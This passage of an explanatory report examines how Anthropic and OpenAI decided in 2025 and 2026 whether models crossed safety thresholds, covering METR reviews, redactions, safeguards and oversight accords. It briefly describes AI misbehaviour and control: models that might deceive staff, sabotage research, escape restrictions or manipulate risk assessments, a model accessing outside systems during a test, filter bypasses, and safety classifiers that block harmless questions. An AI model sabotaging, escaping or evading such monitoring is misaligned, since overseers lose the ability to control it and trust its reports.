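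Doubling the rate means fitting two years of ordinary progress into one. Anthropic's example is a year in which computing power triples and training methods become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years give an 81-fold gain, so a company would have to achieve that in one year to double its rate, and an 18-fold gain would fall far short.

Researchers who work twice as fast don't necessarily double the rate of progress, because they still have to wait for training runs and their extra experiments may lead nowhere. In July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, though others at METR disagreed. The estimate was based on Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024, and it assumed that the code was as good as before. *Twice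 as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR estimated that the models themselves were improving only about twice as fast.

### What a verdict sets in motion

Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Sam McCandlish, the Responsible Scaling Officer, co-founded Anthropic. They make the final decision on the threshold and propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the Trust must approve a risk report only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose much of the danger anyway.

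When a model is judged to have crossed the threshold, an outside review is compulsory only if the public risk report leaves out evidence that readers would need to judge the risk. The chief executive, the officer, the board or the Trust can each rule that the report leaves out such evidence. The Trust would have to approve the reviewer, who would see almost the whole report and could publish any criticism that did not reveal confidential details.

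A verdict could also slow the company down, but only in two cases. If Anthropic had a model past the threshold and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it would delay development as needed until it could make a strong case that it had contained the risk of catastrophe. It would also delay if it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model was better protected. Otherwise, crossing the threshold mainly triggers safety plans, such as logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Anthropic recommends tougher measures for the whole industry, including protecting models from theft by the best-equipped states, but does not promise to adopt them alone.

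Crossing the threshold therefore doesn't have to stop anything. This makes an early verdict less of a burden on Anthropic than it would be under a stricter policy, but also less useful to the public.

Anthropic's 30-day deadline for analysing a riskier internal model is a separate rule, which can apply even when no model has crossed the threshold.

### February: Opus 4.6 and the staff survey

In early February 2026, an older version of the policy was still in force. Its lower threshold for automated research was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like.

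If Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic was unsure of its tests, so it published a sabotage risk report anyway. It had done something similar in 2025, when it added safeguards to another model before settling whether that model needed them. Publishing the report meant that a mistaken verdict in February would have done less harm.

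The verdict rested mainly on the survey of 16 staff members. Anthropic followed up only with the five whose first answer was not "unlikely". METR had more serious objections, including that the lowest probability anyone could choose was "unlikely", which the form defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had thought there was a 40% chance that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, they would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it impossible.

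The wording may also have pushed staff towards reassuring answers. The form began with a statement that their answers were a main input for "ruling out or in" a stricter level of safeguards, and the key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR was also sceptical that people can judge how AI affects their own productivity, because of the results of its controlled trials with programmers.

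Anthropic reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." In fact, 15 of the 16 participants gave answers below 50%, and one never directly answered. One more answer would hardly have changed the verdict, but Anthropic counted the missing answer in its own favour, and nobody questioned the sentence until an outside reviewer did.

METR also thought the survey asked about the wrong thing, because AI could speed up progress dramatically without replacing researchers altogether. Research might still advance very quickly if models wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose what to investigate.

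METR began its review on 6 March, sent Anthropic a draft on 14 April and delivered two versions on 27 April. The first assessed the risk report as it stood, and the second assumed that Anthropic would correct the sentence about the survey. METR (2026) published both on 8 May, 87 days after Anthropic announced its verdict, and recommended the first to readers. By then Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the risk report nor the review covered.

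On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's own tests persuaded it, along with months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic was probably right about Opus 4.6, but it cleared the model before the best evidence for doing so was available. Much of that evidence did not exist on 10 February.

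### A threshold that kept changing

Anthropic rewrote the threshold in February, April and July, which makes its verdicts hard to compare. The version in force on 10 February had one threshold for automating entry-level research and a higher one for dramatically speeding up AI progress. Two weeks later, version 3.0 defined the speed-up as making two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year. In April, version 3.1 clarified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity.

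The July revision dealt with a harder case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI models used to gain 10 points a year on some index. The easy improvements have run out, so progress would now be 5 points a year without AI tools, but the tools keep it at 10. AI has doubled the rate from what it would otherwise be, yet models are improving no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not count as crossing the threshold. As long as the slowdown keeps cancelling out the help from AI, progress stays steady and no runaway loop begins.

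This is a sensible account of what the threshold is for. But the revision also removed one possible way of crossing it. The next risk report covers models as of 15 July, a week after the revision. Anthropic explained the change openly in the policy's changelog, writing that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". No published evidence suggests that it made the change to avoid a verdict.

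Anthropic also changed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, which shows how much the wording can matter. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold once covered AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic wrote in August that its models might give such groups significant help but did not meet the new threshold. The company explained that the new wording better fits the threat it worries about. Still, a body that can change the threshold as well as judge whether a model meets it may never have to announce that a model crossed the original one.

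### August: slightly below two

Anthropic published its next risk report in mid-August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company did not plan to release Model 2, an internal model that appeared more powerful than its best Mythos model, but it was not slowing development in general. Withholding a model from customers does little to reduce the risk behind the automated-research threshold, because that risk comes from researchers using models inside the company.

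Anthropic decided that it had not met the automated-research threshold, but it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, according to SiliconANGLE. Its clearest tests no longer registered improvements. It said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but had not yet doubled its speed.

The private version of the report was less definite. Brinsa recounts that its central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read the private version, calculated from its figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

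Whether the private estimate of 1.97 meets the threshold depends on how sure Anthropic has to be. Under the policy, Anthropic must observe or expect the doubling, but it need only be plausible that automation explains it. Anthropic doesn't define "expect" as a probability. If it means "think more likely than not", the estimate fell just short of the threshold. However, METR describes the threshold as an early warning, and a warning that comes only when a doubling is as likely as not may be too late to be much use.

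METR thought it plausible that the threshold had been crossed by 15 July, though most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking it had not. METR also agreed that the models of that date posed a low risk of catastrophe, so even if the verdict was late, the delay probably did little direct harm. The public wording was still a problem, because the company told readers that the threshold had not been crossed when its own analysts thought it plausible that it had.

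The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report, but it had not done so when Mowshowitz commented on the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR reviewed parts of the report anyway, by agreement with the company. The Trust is also a weaker check than it may seem because, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders can overrule it if the employees support them.

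### Why the evidence arrives late

Anthropic has told investors that much of its evidence on acceleration comes from "lagging indicators", measures that change some time after the thing they measure. A model's test scores reflect research finished months earlier, and random error in the scores adds to the delay.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company's models gain one point a month on an index, and that on 1 January the rate doubles to two points a month. The company finishes a model every three months, and any score may be off by up to four points either way. The model finished at the end of March is three points above the old trend, which could be chance. The one finished at the end of June is six points above it, which is hard to dismiss as chance. Even an honest company would need six months to see the change, and by then it would have made a year's progress at the old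 rate.

METR spent eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, trying to measure the acceleration at Anthropic. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did not ask to try the unreleased models. They dated each model from the day most employees could use it, because an unreleased model may already be speeding up work on its successor.

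Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's progress had jumped once and then continued at the old pace. Including the newer internal models made a lasting change in pace look more likely. An outsider who watches only product launches would therefore tend to notice the acceleration later than the company does.

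METR's main estimate was that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. The threshold of 2 lies well inside the 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

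The choice of baseline also adds doubt. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with the company's fastest extended progress without much help from AI. If the earlier period was unusually slow, as METR thought possible, recent progress would look less impressive against a faster period.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor. The policy requires only that a substantial contribution from automation be plausible, so that condition could be met even if METR's guess is far off.

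In its spring review, METR had advised Anthropic to rely more on leading indicators, such as how efficiently its training methods use computing power, because these may change before test scores do. By autumn, Anthropic had shown METR such estimates, along with forecasts for future models, but did not let METR describe them in public. Anthropic's concern that disclosure would help competitors is believable. The evidence that could support an early verdict is also what competitors would most like to have, so an early verdict will usually be harder for the public to check.

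Anthropic warns in its policy that, after the threshold, AI systems might do much of the research behind its risk assessments and might be able to manipulate the results. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) already includes Claude's review of the company's misalignment assessment.

### What METR was allowed to publish

Anthropic did not pay METR for its work, but METR's publication terms varied during the year. For its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drafted a summary that Anthropic could review and edit. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under a veto like the one that covered METR's spring review. They had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced better access for outside evaluators, and they expected different terms in future.

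| METR's work | Published in 2026 | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research, February risk report | 8 May | Private documents and answers to questions | Could veto or redact, and did neither |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Scores on 212 tests, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days with the model | Could edit, with METR approving the final text |
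| Misalignment, August risk report | 20 October | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact, and did neither |
| Pace of AI research | 5 November | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Could redact, and removed most of the most informative evidence |

In 2026, the redactions kept far more from the public than the veto did. When METR's reviewers were working mainly from a risk report, they had little secret material to reveal. In the autumn they learned much more, and Anthropic redacted most of what had influenced them. METR could share its overall conclusions about risk and say which findings depended on redacted evidence, but readers had to take its word for what that evidence contained.

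McCandlish, who shares the final decision on the threshold, defended the redactions as protecting commercially sensitive details. According to Brinsa, he also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

Anthropic also controlled what METR investigated. Midway through the autumn work, before METR had reached any conclusion, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report how they allocate computing power, and said that the company planned to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. That monitoring would restore much of what METR lost, but METR could not insist on the check when it wanted it.

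METR has its own weaknesses as an outside evaluator. One member of the autumn team had received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague without this conflict to check that person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic's policy on compulsory outside reviews bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff, but these minimum conditions do not mention job offers.

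The reviews were slow as well. In a compulsory review, Anthropic would ask for public comments within 30 days. METR took 52 days to deliver its spring review and published its findings on automated research about twelve weeks after the August report. The autumn project was far larger than an ordinary review, so some of the extra time was worth it. But when an evaluator takes three months to check a claim about fast-moving research, the company will often have already replaced the models involved.

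### The share prospectus

On 1 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft Form S-1, the document an American company files with the SEC before it first sells shares to the public. The public version followed on 26 October and includes the prospectus, which describes the company's business and the risks to investors. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

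Anthropic revised what it told investors about the threshold twice in the next fifteen days. Zinner compares the versions:

| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards |
| 2 November | This had already happened in the past, and the company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold |

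METR published its findings on 5 November, between the two amendments. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's text, so its staff would have read the findings before they came out. METR's work may therefore have influenced the amendments, although Anthropic has not said so.

By then, outsiders were reaching similar conclusions. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had not worked on the assessment, wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already, based on her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy. She was judging later evidence than her colleagues who had leaned the other way about July, so their views do not contradict each other.

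Anthropic based its November verdict on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It had not concluded that any current model met the threshold. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it wrote that it did not think the model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are consistent, since a company can expect its progress to double without believing any particular model has caused the doubling.

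But the distinction may matter for outside review. The policy requires that review when a risk report covers a model that Anthropic judges to have crossed the threshold. A strict reader could argue that no such model exists yet, so the November verdict does not trigger the rule. However, the policy also lists outside review of risk reports among Anthropic's plans for this threshold, so the narrow reading would go against those plans. In the filing, Anthropic said only that it was "evaluating the implications" and that more reports would follow.

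Anthropic disclosed the verdict to potential investors in its prospectus, but Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page as of 12 November. Anthropic also did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

The length of the lag depends on which evidence one considers sufficient. The verdict came 118 days after 15 July, the date by which METR thought a crossing was plausible, but only 12 days after METR finished its work inside the company. If only observed results should count, Anthropic was early, because it acted on a forecast. It could do so because the policy's threshold includes expectations. This is probably the best feature of the policy's wording, because a company that had to wait for its test scores would reach the verdict later even with the best intentions.

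### What the timing was worth

The share sale gave Anthropic reasons both to delay the verdict and to give it promptly. A company seeking investors may not want to announce that it has reached a threshold for runaway AI progress. Governments could respond by restricting the company, and investors might worry that safety measures would delay its products. Amodei and McCandlish also had a personal interest, since founders usually own large stakes in their companies.

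On the other hand, faster research was part of Anthropic's pitch to investors. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the business plan centers on AI that improves AI, and the company warns that it would lose to its rivals without it. An investor who accepts that plan would welcome a doubling in the pace of progress, so an executive who cared only about the share price might have wanted to declare the threshold met as early as possible.

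The law also encouraged disclosure. Investors can sue a company whose prospectus is misleading or leaves out important facts it was required to include. Anthropic faces no comparable threat from investors under its safety policy, and it can describe an estimate of 1.97 as less than two in a voluntary risk report without much danger of a lawsuit. Lawyers probably reviewed the threshold paragraph in the prospectus more carefully than usual, and they may have preferred to announce a crossing early rather than explain later why the company had kept quiet.

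Anthropic did not urgently need the money. By Mowshowitz's account, it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. But it had committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, so it would eventually need much more money from customers or investors.

No published source shows that anyone at Anthropic timed a verdict for profit. In the S&P case, investigators obtained emails in which managers discussed market share while deciding when to release a model. Nobody has published anything similar from Anthropic, and the redactions in METR's work cover research data rather than discussions of the share sale. METR's reviewers had unusual access, but they studied the pace of research, not the decision-makers' motives.

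The errors in the reassuring direction are better documented. Anthropic rechecked only the worrying answers in its survey, counted a missing answer as a reassuring one, and told the public in August that acceleration was below two, a claim it made with less certainty in its private report. If Anthropic had just been careless, some of its errors should have been in the alarming direction. But there are only a few cases, none is decisive, and Anthropic itself gave METR the documents that exposed them. Its decision in November to act on a forecast is also some evidence against the idea that it delays bad news for as long as it can.

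The forecast should become easier to judge in 2027. Anthropic's next risk report, due by mid-February, must again address the threshold. If the company also lets a reviewer see the forecasts behind the November verdict, the reviewer can compare them with what the next models do.

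## OpenAI and Anthropic: safeguards applied before a threshold was settled

Anthropic relied partly on a forecast when it announced that it had met its automated-research threshold. Eighteen months earlier, in May 2025, it had released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against biological weapons, although it had not decided whether the model needed them. OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent in July 2025. Neither company waited for proof, which does not fit well with the idea that AI companies always put off bad news. But in February 2026 OpenAI left another question unresolved, and this time it acted as if the answer were "no".

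### Claude Opus 4 and the biological-weapons threshold

Anthropic's policy at the time sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model needed the third level, ASL-3, if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

To test this, Anthropic ran a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. In the system card for the Claude 4 models, Anthropic reports that the internet group scored 25% on average and the Opus 4 group 63%, about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic had decided in advance that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 would add significant risk.

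Opus 4 was therefore narrowly within Anthropic's own limit. Anthropic gave each score a margin of 13 percentage points. If the internet group's true score had been 20%, the ratio would have been above 3.

Other tests gave mixed results. Opus 4 scored 83% on one long virology task, above the 80% that Anthropic took as a sign that a model needed ASL-3, and 72% on another, in a range that called for more testing. Specialists from the consultancy Deloitte saw substantially more risk in some parts of the process. But the model beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, far short of the 27 that would have worried Anthropic, and everyone in the planning trial made critical mistakes. Ho and Berg, of the research group Epoch AI, asked exactly how Anthropic had got from its tests to its decision.

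The policy is part of the answer. Anthropic explained at the launch that it had to apply the higher standard if a model reached the threshold or if it had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic called its decision precautionary, but its rule left it little choice if it wanted to release the model without having ruled out the danger. Uncertainty triggered the safeguards here, whereas in most of the earlier cases it prevented them from being applied. A provisional suspension in athletics also takes effect before a verdict, but a suspended athlete has to stop competing, while Opus 4 went on sale.

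*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how Anthropic added classifiers, separate models that monitor conversations as they happen and block a narrow range of dangerous answers. The classifiers needed a "moderate" amount of extra computing power and sometimes blocked harmless questions. Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the model from theft, and 5.2% of its staff worked in security or closely related roles. It had begun preparing after its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, showed some improvement on weapons-related tests.

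Anthropic had also written the standard, so it had a say in how burdensome an early "yes" would be. The classifiers at first covered only biological weapons. The security standard did not cover state hackers who target the company specifically or employees with regular access to the systems that run the model. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released at the same time, stayed under the lighter rules.

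Anthropic said it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove the safeguards if they proved unnecessary. With the safeguards in place, the company had little reason to hurry. Fifteen months later, it had reworded the threshold and was still writing that its models "might" give significant help.

### ChatGPT agent and a series of small steps

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds in each area of danger, called High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI treated the agent as High, although its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could give novices such help.

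The agent was better than o3, an OpenAI model from that April, at tasks that depended on finding scattered research. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten very hard biology questions that o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. The agent scored below the median expert at correcting faulty laboratory protocols. Seven experts invited by OpenAI spent three to five hours each with a version that had no safeguards. They thought it could save trained researchers days of work, but that its errors could set back even a semi-experienced person by months.

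OpenAI acted mainly because its earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of High and the agent was a little better. This is a good reason, because a company that asks only whether each new model is much more dangerous than the last could answer "no" ten times in a row and still end up far past the threshold.

But the same reasoning suggests that OpenAI might have acted sooner. If o3 was on the cusp of High, OpenAI may not have been able to rule out that it was already there. By July OpenAI had spent more than a year on biological safeguards, and it may have found it easier to call a model High once the safeguards were ready. Or it may have prepared them because it saw the threshold coming, as a careful company should. The published documents fit both accounts.

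The safeguards covered all of the agent's traffic. A fast filter picked out conversations about biology, and a second model checked whether an answer could help someone make a weapon. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, about 35% of what the second model flagged was harmless. OpenAI accepted that the safeguards would block some safe uses. The company could also ban users and planned to give approved researchers a less restricted version.

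Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, also told Fortune (2025) that the company had turned on the safeguards without definitive evidence. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised this as a practice other developers could copy. OpenAI did the same a few weeks later, when it treated its GPT-5 reasoning model as High in biology on the same grounds. It had already built the filters by then, so the second decision was probably much easier than the first.

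### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing test

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, reported that the company believed it had finally taken the lead in AI coding, a closely watched race in the industry. The model was also the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, meaning that it might remove the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale.

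OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three sets of hacking tests. A model had to pass all three before OpenAI would consider it High, though passing did not prove that it was. Every earlier model had failed at least one. GPT-5.3-Codex passed them all, and in simulated computer networks it completed 12 of 15 attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI was not certain that the model was High but could not rule it out, so it applied safeguards against misuse by customers.

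The framework also required OpenAI to guard against misalignment when using such a model internally on a large scale. Here, misalignment meant the risk that the model would deceive staff, sabotage research or escape its restrictions. OpenAI was monitoring its staff's use of Codex, but only after the fact, and it acknowledged that such monitoring could not prevent harm as an adequate safeguards report for internal use would require.

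In the system card, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these protections only for a model that was High in cybersecurity and also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that the group had misread them.

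Both readings have some support in the text. The framework lists thresholds, risks and safeguards in separate columns. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use, without any condition about autonomy, which favours the Midas Project's reading. The risks column uses the words "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy to describe how a model might get around OpenAI's controls. A reader could reasonably infer that the protection is required only for models that pose this risk. But another part of the framework already proposes a misalignment report for any High model with long-range autonomy, so the line about cybersecurity adds little on OpenAI's reading.

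Outsiders had already noticed that the wording was unclear. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 version, concluded that a High rating in cybersecurity "probably" triggered the protections. *ChatGPT Agent*, a July 2025 commentary on that product's launch, called the triggers ambiguous and observed that OpenAI did not seem to measure autonomy at all. OpenAI was right that the wording was unclear, but it had had more than six months since that commentary to fix it.

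Even if OpenAI's reading is right, someone still had to decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no robust test for this and no settled threshold. It relied on substitutes, such as a public test of how well models work at a computer's command line, and on its own experts' judgement.

| Question about GPT-5.3-Codex | State of the evidence | How OpenAI treated it | What a "yes" required |
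|---|---|---|---|
| Is it High in cybersecurity? | Passed all three sets of tests, which do not prove it | Yes, because OpenAI could not rule it out | Safeguards on customers' use |
| Does it have long-range autonomy? | No robust test, only substitutes and expert opinion | No, because OpenAI had no evidence that it did | Safeguards on OpenAI's own use |

OpenAI was uncertain about both questions but put the burden of proof on opposite sides. If a company needs evidence before it answers "yes" and has no test that could supply it, the answer will be "no" however capable the model is, even if nobody hides a result or argues for delay. The company can also truthfully say that the model "did not demonstrate" the ability, as OpenAI's spokesperson told Nolan.

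OpenAI may still have been right about the model. It failed three of the simulated attacks and solved none of the harder multi-stage scenarios set by Irregular, an outside security company, which also found that it often gave up or asked for hints. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low rates of covert deceptive behaviour. But OpenAI itself wrote that the network tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". A US government testing centre saw the model make new findings after tens of hours of analysis, and Apollo found the model better at sabotage than any it had tested before. Under the rule OpenAI used for hacking ability, this evidence would have made "no" hard to defend.

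### What California's law adds

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so the dispute was potentially its first test. According to Nolan, the law requires large AI companies to follow their published frameworks for preventing catastrophes, which it defines as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. It also forbids misleading statements about their compliance. Penalties can reach millions of dollars.

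The law requires a company to follow its safety plan, but the company still writes the plan. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought this made a violation especially embarrassing, because a company need only choose a plan, be honest about it and change it when necessary. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

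The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, which left two readings of the framework and no public ruling on either. A court would have to decide how freely a company may explain its own wording on the day it releases a model. It might also have to decide whether a company can satisfy a safety condition by pointing out that it cannot test for that condition.

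In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the European Union's code for general-purpose AI. OpenAI described its older Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond the law. If regulators treat the new document as the binding one, promises made only in the older one may become harder to enforce.

### Who decides, and by when

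Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, leaders from different parts of the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees these decisions. Internal experts, including the advisory group, judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, so no outsider had to agree.

Google DeepMind also decides internally. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company uses early-warning tests to show when a model may be approaching a threshold. If a test gives a warning, the company draws up a response. If a model passes the threshold, a governance body within Google must accept the case that it is safe before the company releases it generally.

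Neither framework sets a fixed number of days for reaching a verdict. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model, and Google DeepMind must finish its review before general release. The launch therefore acts as a deadline, but the company chooses the date.

More testing before a launch delays sales, and Anthropic had found that a model's status takes longer to settle the closer the model is to a threshold. This helps explain why Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards in 2025 before the question was settled, which let them start selling in the meantime. Waiting has the opposite effect when staff are already using a model, because their work can continue until someone decides that the model has crossed the threshold.

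### When an early "yes" is cheap

In the earlier example, a crossed threshold does $100 million of harm a day, and a company that bears a tenth of that harm never gains by acting if acting costs $10 million a day. If safeguards cost only $1 million a day, the same company gains by applying them as soon as it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the model has crossed the threshold. If acting instead means withdrawing a product that earns $50 million a day, even a company that bears half the harm never gains by acting. These figures are invented, but they show how a company with the same conflict of interest could act early in one case and late in another.

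Filters for biology lost relatively little business, because most customers never ask how to grow a virus, and those who do can usually still use the product for everything else. Hacking is harder to separate from ordinary work, because people who defend computer systems need many of the same skills as attackers. OpenAI therefore gave logged-in users access to the model's advanced hacking abilities by default and asked only frequent users of the riskier ones to prove who they were. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) shows that the company extended this approach to a general-purpose model a month later.

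Deciding early that a model needs safeguards can constrain a company less than it seems to, because the company also decides whether those safeguards are good enough. Before the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, testers found six methods that got all of a set of forbidden requests past its main filter. The UK's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI judged that its other defences were sufficient and launched the model while it worked on the gaps.

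Safeguards against misalignment would have burdened OpenAI's own researchers. The monitoring it added in August, which had a 20% computing overhead, gives a rough idea of that burden. No published record shows that the burden influenced how OpenAI read its framework in February, but OpenAI had more to lose from answering "yes" to the autonomy question than from adding another set of customer filters.

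A Critical rating would cost OpenAI even more, because the 2025 framework requires it to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified strong enough safeguards. In August 2026, when it had only preliminary evidence about Astra, OpenAI said it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI was also tightening its research systems and preparing a new version of the framework.

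OpenAI's pause is the best evidence that a company will sometimes act early even when it is costly. But it came only after an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during a test, so OpenAI was also responding to an incident. The pause affected future training and took nothing away from customers.

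## The White House accord: outside auditors hired by the AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic have so far judged their own models, but they and four other AI companies have now promised to hire outside auditors. The chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk of xAI. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Each of the six companies has until 31 December to hire its auditor, which it will choose and pay itself.

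### Four layers of control

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, watching for risks such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons. An internal team will check that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will check separately, and an independent committee of the board will receive reports from everyone involved. Large companies handle their accounts in much the same way.

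The accord gave no dates. The companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them, and each leaves a good deal to the company:

| Deadline | Commitment | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and authority |
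| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Which auditor, and on what terms |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | How long the work will take |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | What the standards contain |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee | Whether the meeting happens on time |

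The auditor arrives a month before the standards are due. A company could ask its new auditor to help write them, and the auditor would then be checking its own work.

The auditor assesses whether the controls work, not whether a model has crossed a threshold. An auditor could confirm that Anthropic surveyed its staff as planned without judging whether Claude could replace a researcher. But since the controls include monitoring what models can do, an auditor with broad instructions could also ask whether the company would notice a crossing in time. The scope of the audit depends largely on the contract, and the published commitments name no auditors and give no terms. No company appears to have announced an appointment under the accord by early December.

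### No penalty, no test of independence, no finishing date

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no way to enforce the accord. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

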